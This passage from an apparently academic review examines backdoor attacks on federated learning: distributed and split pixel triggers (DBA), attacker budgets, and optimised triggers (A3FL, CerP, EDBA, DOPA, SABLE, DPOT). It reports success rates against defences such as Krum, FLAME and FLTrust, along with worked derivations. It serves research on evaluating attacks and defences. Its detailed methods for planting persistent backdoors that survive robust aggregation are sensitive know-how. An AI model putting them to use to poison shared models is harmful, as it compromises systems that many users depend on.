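Xie and colleagues then varied the trigger in the single-shot setting. Wider bars raised both the ASR and its persistence, but beyond a certain width the gains were small. When each piece was a single pixel on MNIST, the ASR was low. A lone attacker with the full four-pixel trigger also did poorly, and its ASR fell below 10% within four rounds. Gu and colleagues' one-pixel trigger had worked almost perfectly on MNIST, but their attacker controlled all the training and no honest clients trained the model afterwards.

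To test location, they moved the whole pattern from the top left corner through the centre to the bottom right. On MNIST, the attack worked well near the corners and badly in the middle. Forty rounds after the attack, the reported figure was 91.57% for the top left corner and 1.45% for the centre. The paper calls this main accuracy, but it is almost certainly ASR, since random guessing among ten digits would give an accuracy of about 10%. The results on the loan data were similar. A trigger on features that mattered little to the classifier kept an ASR of 85.72% after 20 rounds, while one on important features fell to 0%.

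These results and the theory of solvable models both favour unused inputs, whereas Gong and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had more success with influential pixels. Federated learning may explain some of the difference. Honest clients keep training on the pixels that matter for the main task, which gradually overwrites a backdoor that depends on them. A pixel that is easy to exploit in a finished model may therefore be a poor choice in a model that others keep training.

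The gap between the bars also affected the attack. With no gap, the attack still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet but faded faster. With the bars in the four corners of the image, the ASR was low on all three image datasets. Xie and colleagues suggest that convolutional filters, which each cover a small area, could not detect such a spread-out pattern as one trigger. They recommended a gap greater than zero, and later papers mostly kept their compact layout.

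### Four attackers against one

For a fair comparison, Xie and colleagues gave DBA and the lone attacker nearly the same total number of trigger pixels. But DBA still had four attackers, so the test changed both the number of attackers and whether the trigger was split.

An appendix to their paper partly corrects this by letting the lone attacker inject four times, with a quarter of the usual poisoned examples in each batch. DBA then did better on MNIST and the loan data, and the lone attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Xie and colleagues say this comparison isn't entirely fair, because one client attacks four times while each DBA client attacks once. In another version, the lone attacker kept the usual share of poisoned examples but used only a quarter of its data each time, and DBA lasted longer on all three image datasets.

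Later attacks often needed even more clients. FCBA gives each malicious client a different combination of pieces, leaving out only the empty set and the full trigger. A trigger with m pieces has 2ᵐ − 2 such combinations, or 14 for four pieces and 510 for nine. In *SADBA*, Feng, Lai and colleagues point out that a system of 100 clients cannot contain 510 malicious ones. Their attack samples from the combinations, so it can run with fewer clients, and it chooses the trigger's position separately for each image. They also found that triggers with more pieces worked better in large systems, which they attribute to the larger number of malicious clients.

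Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies and found none that compared a split trigger with the full trigger used by the same attackers. They also looked at fifteen papers that used DBA to evaluate other attacks or defences. Four did not report how many clients ran DBA, and none measured whether a single piece of the trigger worked by itself.

### What an attack spends

To make such comparisons explicit, Lian and colleagues define an attacker budget with five parts:

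- the number of malicious clients;
- U, the number of malicious updates they submit;
- P, the number of poisoned examples behind those updates;
- Ω, the total weight of those updates in the aggregation;
- Q, the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned examples.

This differs from the trigger budget k, which limits the pixels changed in a single image. In the original DBA comparison, the two attacks had nearly equal Q, but the distributed attack had about four times as much of everything else.

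No comparison between a split and a full trigger can match both P and Q. Suppose four clients share a 24-pixel trigger made of four 6-pixel pieces:

| Attack | Poisoned examples (P) | Trigger pixels per example | Total trigger pixels (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | 400 | 24 | 9,600 |
| One piece per client | 400 | 6 | 2,400 |
| Full trigger, fewer examples | 100 | 24 | 2,400 |

When both attacks use 400 poisoned examples, the split attack changes only a quarter as many pixels in total as the full-trigger attack. Cutting the full-trigger attack to 100 examples makes the pixel totals equal, but then the split attack has four times as many poisoned examples. The pixel total (Q) is the number of poisoned examples (P) multiplied by the pixels changed per example, so matching both P and Q would require changing the same number of pixels in each example, and the trigger would no longer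 be split.

Lian and colleagues mostly matched the poisoned examples, along with the updates and their weight. In some runs they matched the pixels instead.

### The 875 runs

Their experiment has three main arms:

- a lone attacker with the full trigger;
- a full-trigger group, in which four attackers all use the full trigger;
- a split group, in which the same four attackers use one piece each.

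Comparing the lone attacker with the full-trigger group shows the effect of adding attackers, and comparing the full-trigger group with the split-trigger group shows the effect of splitting the trigger. In each three-way comparison, all arms had the same data and the same sequence of randomly selected clients.

The system had 100 clients, and the server averaged the updates of ten in each round. The malicious clients used DBA's bars and did not scale their updates. In the main setting, the server selected clients at random for 200 rounds. In another, the malicious clients took part in every one of 20 rounds. Both schedules give an average of 80 malicious updates. The attackers then left, and 100 rounds of honest training followed.

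The main experiment had 510 runs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, with two networks for each dataset. Twenty of these runs did not complete. Lian and colleagues then added 365 runs to follow up the results, for a total of 875. On CIFAR-10, with random selection and no defence, the average ASRs over five repetitions were:

| Network | Attackers | ASR when the attack ends | ASR after 100 honest rounds |
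|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Lone attacker | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Full-trigger group | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Split group | 86.4% | 43.6% |
| VGG-11 | Lone attacker | 46.3% | 23.7% |
| VGG-11 | Full-trigger group | 81.1% | 60.8% |
| VGG-11 | Split group | 75.4% | 44.3% |

Adding attackers raised the ASR in every repetition of all 30 comparisons. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest came from a Fashion-MNIST test with 14 attackers, but gains reached 64.6 points with four attackers.

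Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the average ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both groups had the same opportunity for tuning. Without equal tuning, the split group trailed by up to 56.1 points with the compact layout on small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Lian and colleagues had first set the number of passes each attacker made through its data to what the full-trigger group needed. Two passes were enough for the full trigger but often too few for a single bar. When they chose the best of two, four or six passes for each group, both used six and the split group came out slightly ahead, with a lead after 100 honest rounds of 4.9 points on Fashion-MNIST and 8.7 on MNIST.

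The 2026 audit also reproduced DBA's single-shot attack on CIFAR-10, with scaled updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 further rounds, the split group's ASR was 8.5 points higher than that of a lone attacker who injected once, which agrees with DBA's original claim. The full-trigger group's ASR was 22.8 points higher than that lone attacker's. When a lone attacker injected the whole trigger four times, the ASR came within 6.1 points of the full-trigger group's, so it was also higher than the split group's on average.

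The attack schedule had a large effect on persistence. For the full-trigger group on ResNet-18, attacking in 20 consecutive rounds gave an ASR of 92.0% at the end of the attack, compared with 87.0% for random selection over 200 rounds with a similar number of malicious updates. After 100 honest rounds, the ASR had fallen to 32.0% for the consecutive schedule and 53.2% for random selection. Twelve of the nineteen studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed report no results for a period of honest training after the attack.

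The split attack lasted longer when the clients' pieces overlapped. In another arm, each client used two neighbouring bars, so every bar appeared in two clients' data. On CIFAR-10, this group kept 10 to 14 points more ASR after 100 honest rounds than the split group. It lasted about as well as the full-trigger group while using half as many trigger pixels in training.

### The same bars in different places

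Moving the bars apart changes the mask but leaves the L0 norm at 24 pixels. It also changed which group did better. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split group's lead over the full-trigger group after 100 honest rounds was:

| Layout | Lead of the split group |
|---|---|
| DBA's compact layout | −9.6 points |
| Bars 8 pixels apart | +3.8 points |
| Bars in the four corners | +16.6 points |

With the bars in the corners, the split group won in every repetition. It also won in every repetition on VGG-11 (by 10.0 points), a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 (by 18.5) and German traffic signs (by 2.6). On Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-18, nearly every attack exceeded 99%, so the test could not show a difference between the groups. On the small convolutional networks, the split group did much worse in the corners too, but the attackers again made only two passes through their data, and Lian and colleagues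 did not repeat this test with more passes.

The border alone is unlikely to explain why the corners work better. Moving the bars there raised the full-trigger group's ASR after 100 honest rounds by only 2.3 points, compared with 28.5 for the split group. Lian and colleagues leave open whether the distance between the bars or their absolute position matters more to a split trigger.

Their results on single bars may help explain the difference. After fine-pruning, which had almost no effect on these backdoors, the best single bar had an average ASR of 70.5% in the compact layout and 65.0% in the corners. All four bars together averaged 85.9% and 92.3%, respectively, so combining them raised ASR more when they were far apart. Perhaps the network treats distant bars as separate pieces of evidence, while similar bars a few pixels apart are largely redundant. The experiments did not test this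 explanation.

The success of triggers placed in the corners also conflicts with the low ASRs that Xie and colleagues found there. Their test used scaled single-shot updates and different training settings, and they did not compare the split trigger with a full one in the corners. Their explanation, that the network could not connect distant bars, does not fit the later models, which mostly did not need to connect them.

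### How many pixels does the attacker need at test time?

Xie and colleagues gave a backdoored MNIST model images of a 4 with one of the trigger's four bars added at a time. The model still classified each image as a 4, but it classified the image with all four bars as a 2, the target label. The researchers concluded that a single bar was only a weak attack.

Lian and colleagues measured the ASR of every combination of pieces and found that single pieces were often strong. In models that the split group had backdoored, the best piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. A single piece reached an ASR of at least 80% in 19 of the 60 split-trained models and in none of the 60 models trained on the full trigger. They found no model in any arm in which the full trigger reached 80% while every smaller combination stayed at or below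 20%.

For the 24-pixel CIFAR-10 trigger, this means an attacker can often get most of the effect by changing only 6 pixels. An L0 norm of 24 would then overstate the change needed at test time by a factor of four. The total Q does not measure this change either, because it counts pixels in the training data. A useful description of a split attack therefore gives the number of pixels in each poisoned example and the ASR for each number of pixels added at test time.

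The 86% figure depends on choosing the best of the four pieces after testing them all. A malicious client could choose similarly by testing them on the global model it receives, but an attacker without access to the model would have to guess. The experiments also did not include a condition where all four attackers train on the same 6-pixel bar. If an attacker wants to change only 6 pixels at test time, that may well be a better way to use the same poisoned examples.

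### Filtering and repairing split triggers

Splitting the trigger did not help malicious updates get past the four training-time defences that Lian and colleagues tested. Three of these, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust, discard or down-weight suspicious updates. Under these three rules, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, ASRs were 9.4% to 27.7% for the full-trigger group and 3.0% to 8.8% for the split group. The fourth defence, which limits the size of updates and adds noise, stopped neither group, with ASRs of 71.5% for the full trigger and 60.7% for the split one. These tests used the compact layout and did not include RFA or FoolsGold, so DBA's reported advantage against those two rules remains unexplained but not disproved.

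After training, the corner layout again made a difference. Lian and colleagues repaired some models by training them to ignore the pattern that Neural Cleanse found, using 100 clean images. The ASRs of the full trigger on ResNet-18 were:

| Layout | Group | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | Full-trigger group | 87.0% | 20.9% |
| Compact | Split group | 86.4% | 11.7% |
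| Corners | Full-trigger group | 85.7% | 35.4% |
| Corners | Split group | 92.7% | 58.4% |

No repair removed the full trigger while leaving a single piece working in any model. In the corner layout, the best piece of the split trigger had an average ASR of 11.2% after the repair. The combined pieces survived much better than any single piece. The repairs also lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points across the models tested.

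Lian and colleagues added the corner runs after seeing their main results and describe them as exploratory. Each setting has only five repetitions, so even when all five favour the same group, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiments cover fixed patches in image classification, mostly with plain averaging. They do not cover triggers that the attacker optimises during training, where splitting might have a different effect.

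## Optimising only the trigger's values: A3FL and later federated attacks

DBA's bars stay white throughout the attack, even though every malicious client receives the current global model and could use it to find more effective colours. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses the global model to optimise the trigger's values, but keeps its location and shape fixed as a 5 by 5 square in the top left corner. Several later attacks also focus on the values, but not all of them limit the trigger to a few pixels.

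### What each attack limits

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same corner square as A3FL. *Poisoning with Cerberus* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a trigger to the image and limits how far optimisation can move it from its initial form. EDBA, the attack in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also adds its trigger to the image. SABLE, the attack in *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026), uses realistic objects such as sunglasses as triggers. *Color Matters* (2026), by the same three researchers, compares black and white versions of such objects.

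| Attack | Limit on the number of changed elements | Limit on the size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 25 pixels | None stated |
| DOPA | 25 pixels, or 100 on TinyImageNet | A soft L2 penalty before the main search |
| Cerberus Poisoning | None stated | L2 distance from the initial trigger |
| EDBA on images | None stated | None stated |
| EDBA on text | A fixed number of words | Does not apply |
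| SABLE and *Color Matters* | None | None |

An L2 limit does not keep a trigger sparse. For a small change d with an L2 norm of at most φ, the change that lowers the loss most is

d = −φg/‖g‖₂,

where g is the gradient. Take g = (0.5, −2, 1, −0.1), the gradient from the SIBA example, and φ = 0.1. The result is d = (−0.022, 0.087, −0.044, 0.004), which changes all four entries. Top-k selection with k = 2 would leave the first and last entries alone.

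On a photograph, almost every pixel has a nonzero gradient. A search like Cerberus Poisoning's can therefore start from a small patch and end with a trigger that slightly changes nearly the whole image. Its L0 norm may reach 1,024 pixels while its L2 norm hardly changes. A3FL can change only 25 of the 1,024 pixels, but it can change them by any amount.

### A trigger that works locally and fails globally

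A malicious client trains a model on its own poisoned data, but the attacker needs the trigger to work on the next global model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues measured the attack success rate on both models. With five malicious clients and plain averaging, every attack they tested reached about 100% on the client's model. F3BA also optimises its trigger, but its success rate on the global model stayed below 20% for the first few rounds.

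Averaging explains much of the gap. Suppose that an image flips to the target label once that label's score rises by 5 points. After local training, the client's model adds 8 points when the trigger is present, which is enough to flip the image. The server then averages this update with nine honest ones, so only about 0.8 points remain. A white square that had no effect before training now fails, while a square whose colours already raised the score by 4.5 points reaches 5.3 and succeeds. This example uses invented numbers and assumes the model is linear, but it shows why optimised values can matter more after aggregation than before it.

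Honest clients also keep changing the global model. The attacker cannot see their data and does not know how the server will combine the updates. A3FL therefore prepares for the case where the global model learns to ignore the trigger.

### Rehearsing against a model that unlearns the trigger

Let G be the current global model, v the trigger values and x′ an image with the trigger. A3FL solves

minimise over v: the average of L(G, x′, y*) + λL(H, x′, y*),

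where y* is the target label and H is a copy of G that has been trained to give x′ its correct label. The first term asks the trigger to work on the current model. The second asks it to work on a model that has learned to resist it.

The client starts with H equal to G. It then alternates between several gradient steps on the trigger values, with both models fixed, and one step on H to train H to classify the triggered images correctly. Finally, the client discards H, adds the finished trigger to a quarter of its training images, relabels them, and trains its local model in the ordinary way.

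Suppose a white square has a loss of 0.1 on G and 2.0 on a model that has unlearned it, while a red square has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. An attacker who considers only G would choose white. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 1.1 for white and 0.7 for red, so A3FL would choose red.

If H unlearns every possible trigger in the square, no choice of v can lower the second term, and trying to lower it may worsen the first. Zhang, Jia and colleagues therefore multiply λ by the cosine similarity between the parameters of H and G, which reduces the weight on H as it moves away from G. H is a deliberately harsh test of the trigger rather than a prediction of what honest clients will do, since they never see the trigger and so never train against it directly.

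### What A3FL achieved, and how much the rehearsal helped

The main experiments used ResNet-18 and 100 clients, and the server selected ten clients at random in each round. Between 1 and 20 clients were malicious, and they attacked only in the last 100 of 2,000 rounds, so a lone malicious client took part in about ten of those rounds. The threat model allows attackers to manipulate their updates, but in these experiments the malicious clients trained with the same settings as honest ones, so the attack relied on poisoned data alone.

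On CIFAR-10 with one malicious client, A3FL reached an ASR of 99.75% against norm clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit. None of the four other attacks exceeded 13.9%. The test set appears to include images of the target class, so an ASR of 10% may mean that the trigger had no effect. A3FL lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.28 percentage points under any defence tested.

Some of those defences greatly reduced clean accuracy even without an attack. Clean accuracy was 92.29% with plain averaging, but 65.59% with the median of the updates and 39.57% with a stricter rule called Bulyan. A server operator would be unlikely to accept either reduction. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained with the median kept a clean accuracy of about 92% even under A3FL, so the low accuracy came from the setup and not from the median itself.

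The trigger's size had little effect once its values were optimised. Under norm clipping, the attack success rate varied by at most 1.75 percentage points across squares from 3 by 3 to 10 by 10 pixels. Size mattered more against CRFL, but only when fewer than five clients were malicious. CRFL clips updates, adds noise and takes a vote among several noisy copies of the model.

With five malicious clients and norm clipping, A3FL's ASR was still above 80% after 1,000 honest rounds. Under another defence, which reverses the learning rate for parameters on which clients disagree, its ASR was 62.37%, while the other attacks fell below 50% in fewer than 150 rounds. These attacks took place late in training, when the global model was changing slowly. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues moved them to the first 100 rounds, all were weaker with one or two malicious clients.

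The rehearsal against H slowed the decline in ASR after the attack ended, but an optimised trigger lasted quite well without it. With 20 malicious clients and plain averaging, the complete attack and a version without H both had an ASR of 100% when the attack ended. After 500 honest rounds, the complete attack had an ASR of 97.66% and the version without H had 93.35%. After 1,000, the figures were 84.65% and 69.01%.

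Under norm clipping, setting the rehearsal's weight to zero or to any of five larger values changed the ASR at the end of the attack by no more than half a point. This counts against the paper's explanation that earlier optimised triggers failed because they ignored future changes in the global model. The version with zero weight ignores those changes too, and it still succeeded. The paper also notes that earlier attacks kept the malicious model close to the global one, and this difference may matter more.

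A3FL was also tested against Krum, which accepts only the update closest to its neighbours in each round. Krum accepted clients with optimised triggers only twice during the attack, less often than clients with fixed triggers. However, A3FL's ASR quickly reached 100% once Krum had accepted one of its updates. Its updates were no harder to spot, so its advantage in this test was that each accepted update had a larger effect. Zhang, Gong and Reiter later compared A3FL with DPOT, which chooses the pixels as well as their values.

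### Tuning the trigger and restraining the model

Cerberus Poisoning (CerP) combines optimised trigger values with model poisoning. Lyu and colleagues tune a shared trigger on the malicious clients' data, then train each malicious model with two extra penalties. One keeps the model close to what the same client would have produced without poisoning. The other reduces the cosine similarity between malicious models, because the FoolsGold defence penalises clients that resemble each other. The malicious clients also use a lower learning rate than honest ones.

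On CIFAR-100, when at most four of the 20 updates the server combined came from malicious clients, CerP had the highest ASR under every defence. It reached 90.76% under Krum, 92.25% under the median and 81.80% under RFA. DBA reached 0.07%, 2.49% and 11.60%, while a group that shared one fixed trigger reached 89.03%, 60.25% and 73.39%. Because the fixed trigger did almost as well as CerP under Krum, much of CerP's lead over DBA there did not require optimisation.

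An ablation that keeps both model penalties and removes only the tuning is more useful for judging trigger values. On loan records, the ASR under Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean was 0% without tuning and at least 99.98% with it, even when the distance penalty was removed. On Fashion-MNIST under Krum, the ASR was 64.67% without tuning, 62.46% without the distance penalty and 94.75% without the similarity penalty. The trigger's values can evidently determine whether poisoned data survive aggregation, at least when the attacker can change any element of the input.

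This attack is hard to compare with the version of CerP that A3FL outperformed. Zhang, Jia and colleagues used a square trigger in the corner for every baseline, which prevents CerP from spreading its changes. They also tested it with as few as one malicious client in 100, who contributed to about one round in ten. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, up to a fifth of the updates in every attacked round could be malicious. Given these differences, the two papers' results can both be correct.

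### Pushing away from the clean answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that honest training dilutes a backdoor that depends on the main task's features. Their attack, EDBA, therefore searches for a trigger T that minimises the cosine similarity between the model's class scores on x and on x + T.

Unlike A3FL's objective, this one contains no target label. A trigger that changes a dog's scores to those of a cat meets the objective even when the target is "airplane". Poisoned training then has to connect the unusual output to the target label. The paper contrasts this with adversarial perturbations, which only push an image across a decision boundary. The contrast seems overstated, because a change designed by gradient search to disrupt a trained model's output is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation.

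EDBA also uses model poisoning, with a penalty on the distance from the global model and separate training settings for malicious clients. With one malicious client every ten rounds for 200 rounds, it reached an ASR of 95.71% on CIFAR-10 and 90.87% on TinyImageNet when clients had different mixtures of classes. In a persistence test on CIFAR-10 with FLAME, which clusters and clips updates and adds noise, the malicious clients left after 400 rounds. EDBA's ASR then stayed high for more than 1,000 honest rounds, while the ASR of BadNets and another baseline declined.

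The paper says that defences such as FLAME easily weaken competing attacks, including A3FL, but in its own table A3FL scored between 99.95% and 100% under all six defences, and EDBA between 99.75% and 100%. The BadNets baseline is also suspicious, since it scored only 9.43% with no defence. Lian and colleagues' fixed trigger usually succeeded with only four malicious clients in 100, so a better-tuned baseline would probably have scored much higher.

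For text, EDBA changes the other half of the trigger. The attacker fixes the number of words to replace and chooses rare words by hand. The search selects only their positions, by replacing each word with a placeholder and measuring

1 − cosine similarity between the original and new outputs.

The attacker then keeps the positions with the highest scores. This resembles top-k selection and does limit the number of changed elements, although the elements are words instead of pixels. On Yelp reviews, the ASR approached 100% after a few malicious updates.

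### One client and several imagined futures

DOPA replaces A3FL's single resistant model with several plausible ones. The attacker makes copies of the global model (three by default) and trains each on a different part of the attacker's data with a different learning rate. These reference models represent directions that clients' updates might take. The attacker then looks for trigger values that produce the target label on all of them.

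Each reference model k gives a gradient gₖ for the trigger values. Qin and colleagues combine these gradients, giving more weight to models on which the trigger already works better, and take longer steps when the gradients agree. Agreement C is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, with negative values counted as zero. If the three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, then

C = (0.8 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.43.

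The step is the usual length multiplied by 1 + λC, so with λ = 1 it is 43% longer.

Before this search, a separate penalty shapes the initial values. It aims for a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.288 and an L2 norm of at most 1. A 5 by 5 colour square cannot satisfy all three. Its 75 values would have an L2 norm of

√(75 × (0.5² + 0.288²)) ≈ 5.

The penalty can only produce a compromise, while the main search has no such limit. Even so, leaving out the penalty made the backdoor fade sooner under the trimmed mean and under added noise.

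In the DOPA experiments, one client in 100 is malicious and the attack window is 50 rounds, so the server selects that client about five times. The attacker starts from a clean pretrained model. The table compares the resulting ASRs on CIFAR-10 with those that Qin and colleagues measured for A3FL. The last column comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues, who made a quarter of the clients malicious.

| Aggregation rule | DOPA, 1% malicious | A3FL, 1% malicious | A3FL, 5% malicious | A3FL, 25% malicious |
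|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 99.20% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 42.75% | 11.18% | 7.85% | 100% |
| Median | 99.87% | 13.42% | 46.03% | 100% |
| FLAME | 99.12% | 8.13% | 17.86% | 100% |
| RFA | 100% | 27.71% | 92.76% | not tested |
| FLTrust | 46.02% | 25.28% | 96.16% | not tested |

A3FL's results under the median and FLAME range from near failure to complete success, depending on the share of malicious clients. The last column also comes from different code, with 200 clients and a much longer attack. So a claim that A3FL "defeats" or "fails against" one of these rules means little without the share of malicious clients and the length of the attack.

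With one client, DOPA clearly outperformed A3FL, except under FLTrust, where A3FL with five clients did better. DOPA's lead grew when data were divided very unevenly among clients. Under plain averaging, its ASR was then 99.99%, compared with 17.02% for A3FL. On TinyImageNet, however, DOPA's ASR was only 20.27% under the median, 1.69% under FLAME and 0.88% under Krum. All the experiments used one fixed random seed, which is a weakness when the result depends on about five updates from a single client.

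DOPA's ASR stayed close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under RFA and FoolsGold, and the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean.

### An attack success rate without a backdoor

In some DOPA runs, Krum rejected every malicious update, yet the final model still gave 40% to 50% of triggered images the target label. Qin and colleagues then tested a saved trigger on a separate ResNet-18 trained only by honest clients. The model had a clean accuracy of 92.21%, and the trigger had an ASR of 50.38%.

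The trigger was therefore already a fairly good universal adversarial perturbation. The 42.75% under Krum in the table may not involve a backdoor. If so, Krum successfully defended the training process, but the deployed model would still be vulnerable to this trigger. The effect did not appear on TinyImageNet.

This fits Lyu and colleagues' theory. For each triggered image, they consider a nearby image that a clean model would treat as the poisoned model treats the triggered one. According to their bounds, the closer the two images are, the less the malicious client has to change its model. If the distance is zero, the trigger already fools the clean model, so no poisoning is necessary. DOPA's trigger fooled the clean model on about half the images, although Lyu and colleagues consider a distance of zero hard to reach in practice.

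This also complicates measurements of persistence. Honest training gradually erases the effects of poisoned updates, but it does not necessarily remove a weakness that honest training created. A persistent ASR could therefore come from either the poisoning or that weakness. DOPA's long-run figures near 100% are well above 50%, so poisoning probably contributed a lot. To measure its contribution, researchers would need to test each optimised trigger on an honestly trained model as well and compare the two ASRs.

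### Changing the colour of a mask

SABLE's triggers are harder to tune. The attacker uses an image-editing model to add sunglasses to a face, or a small blue cap symbol above a stop sign, and discards edits with visible faults. The added object fits each photograph differently, so there is no single mask or list of values to optimise by gradient.

Herath and colleagues therefore work on the malicious model. They train it on clean and triggered versions of the same images and add a penalty of

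max(0, δ − ‖a − b‖²),

where a and b are the features that the network's second-to-last layer computes for the two versions. The penalty disappears once the features are far enough apart. A second penalty limits the distance from the global model, and the client avoids changing the parameters that matter most for clean images. The paper reports high ASRs on faces and traffic signs under plain averaging and four defences, but this is model poisoning, so it doesn't show that natural objects would do as well with poisoned data alone.

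*Color Matters* tests whether the object's colour makes a difference. The task is to classify hair as black, blond, brown or grey, and two of the ten clients are malicious. They add black or white masks or sunglasses to photographs and change the label from black to blond or the reverse. One set of runs uses ordinary poisoned training without a defence, and the other uses SABLE against Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest. The mean ASRs were:

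| Object | Label change | Black, no defence | White, no defence | Black, SABLE and Multi-Krum | White, SABLE and Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black to blond | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Mask | Blond to black | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses | Black to blond | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses | Blond to black | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

The colour closer to the target hair colour had the higher ASR in all eight comparisons. The gaps range from 2.8 to 14.3 points, whereas the paper's summary gives 3 to 7. The largest gap is unreliable because the black mask's ASR in that setting had a standard deviation of 35.5 points.

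Colour mattered much less here than tuning did for CerP on the loan records, perhaps because a mask is a large trigger that a network can learn in either colour. The advantage of a matching colour may arise because a white mask is easier to associate with blond hair during training, or because it already makes a clean model slightly more likely to predict "blond". Testing the edited photographs on a clean model would help distinguish these explanations.

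The experiment also does not strictly isolate the trigger's values. The editing model generates the black and white masks separately, so they can differ in outline and shading, and therefore in which pixels they change. Recolouring exactly the same pixels in each photograph would keep the location and shape fixed.

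## DPOT: optimising location, shape and values for each round

A3FL and DOPA change the colours of a square fixed in one corner. DPOT, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, also changes which pixels the trigger covers. In each round, the malicious clients use the global model they have just received to design a new trigger with at most k elements. They put it on some of their training images, relabel those images and train as usual.

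The first version of the paper, released in May 2024, describes the attack in two algorithms and argues that the resulting updates should be hard to distinguish from honest ones. Duke University's publication record lists it as a preprint.

Zhang and colleagues say that earlier federated attacks use fixed triggers and rely on model poisoning, and they present DPOT as a remedy for both weaknesses. But the experiments on A3FL, an earlier attack, did not use model poisoning, and only the location and shape of its trigger were fixed.

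### What the attacker can see and change

In DPOT's threat model, malicious clients can alter only their training data, because trusted hardware runs the approved training code. Unlike CerP's malicious clients, they can't add a penalty that keeps the update close to the global model or choose their own learning rate.

The attacker must also be able to read the current global model, because both stages of the design use its gradients. Clients in federated learning normally can, but trusted hardware could prevent this, since it can often keep data secret from the machine's owner as well as guarantee which program runs. If the server encrypted the global model so that only the approved program could open it, the client could still poison its data but would need a surrogate model to get gradients for designing a trigger. DPOT therefore assumes hardware that protects the training code but not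 the model. This is reasonable if clients also use the model on their own devices to make predictions.

As with A3FL, the attacker designs the trigger on the current global model and their own images, but it has to work on later global models and other people's images. These differences should matter little when the global model is changing slowly and clients hold similar data.

Changing the trigger every round has another drawback. When all the poisoned images carry the same white square, each round of poisoning reinforces the last. With DPOT, an attacker using the backdoor has to pick one trigger, presumably the latest, and the earlier rounds help only to the extent that their triggers resembled it.

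### Ranking positions, then fitting values

The first stage chooses the mask. Let L(G, x, y*) be the loss of the global model G on image x for the target label y*. The score of element j is

sⱼ = |sum over the images x of ∂L(G, x, y*)/∂xⱼ|,

and top-k selection keeps the k elements with the highest scores. Here are invented gradients for three images with four elements each:

| | Element 1 | Element 2 | Element 3 | Element 4 |
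|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Image B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Image C | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sum | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

With k = 2, the mask marks elements 2 and 4. Element 1 has the largest gradient on any single image, but raising its value would help on images A and C and hurt on image B, so its gradients sum to nearly zero.

In the second stage, the mask m stays fixed and gradient descent adjusts only the values it marks:

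v ← v − ηm · (sum over the images x of ∂L(G, x(1 − m) + vm, y*)/∂v),

where η sets the length of the step. The images inside this gradient carry the trigger, so the second stage takes account of how the chosen elements act together. The first stage considers each element separately. But the second stage can't exchange a poorly chosen element for a better one. SIBA refreshes its mask during the search and clips each change to a narrow range, whereas DPOT chooses a mask once per round and lets the values go anywhere in the valid range.

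### A free shape, and an ambiguous budget

The ranking treats the image as a list of numbers, without regard to which elements are neighbours, so the selected positions can form a block, a line or scattered dots. This optimises the trigger's shape without an extra step. A 5 by 5 square can go in only 28 × 28 = 784 places in a 32 by 32 image, whereas 25 freely chosen pixels can form roughly 10^50 masks.

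Scattered dots are harder to use on physical objects than a solid square. A person can stick a square on a road sign, but isolated pixels would have to line up with the camera's pixel grid. Even the solid square that Li, Zhai and colleagues tested was sensitive to small shifts, and there is little reason to expect dots to tolerate larger ones.

The paper isn't consistent about what k counts. The first algorithm flattens an array with the same shape as the image, so for a colour image the k highest scores belong to k channel values. The description of the experiments, however, refers to pixels.

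Counting pixels rather than channel values triples the number of values the attacker can set, and it can also change which positions the attacker chooses. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 0.5 in all three channels and another has 0.9 in red and 0 in the other two. Ranking channel values puts the second pixel's red value first, while ranking pixels by their total gradient puts the first pixel ahead, by 1.5 to 0.9. The algorithm as written flattens the array and has no rule for combining a pixel's three gradients, so it fits the channel-value reading better. On greyscale images the two readings are the same.

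### Where the largest gradient is the wrong choice

The first stage can fail even on a linear model with three pixels. The model's weights are 3, 2 and −1, the pixels average 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 over the attacker's images, and every value must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker may change one pixel and needs to raise the score as much as possible.

| Pixel | Size of gradient | Best change | Gain in score |
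|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.3 |
| Second | 2 | 0.2 to 1 | 1.6 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 to 0 | 0.5 |

Choosing by gradient selects the first pixel, which is the worst of the three because it is already nearly white and can't be raised much. The second stage will correctly turn it fully white, but the most this can gain is 0.3.

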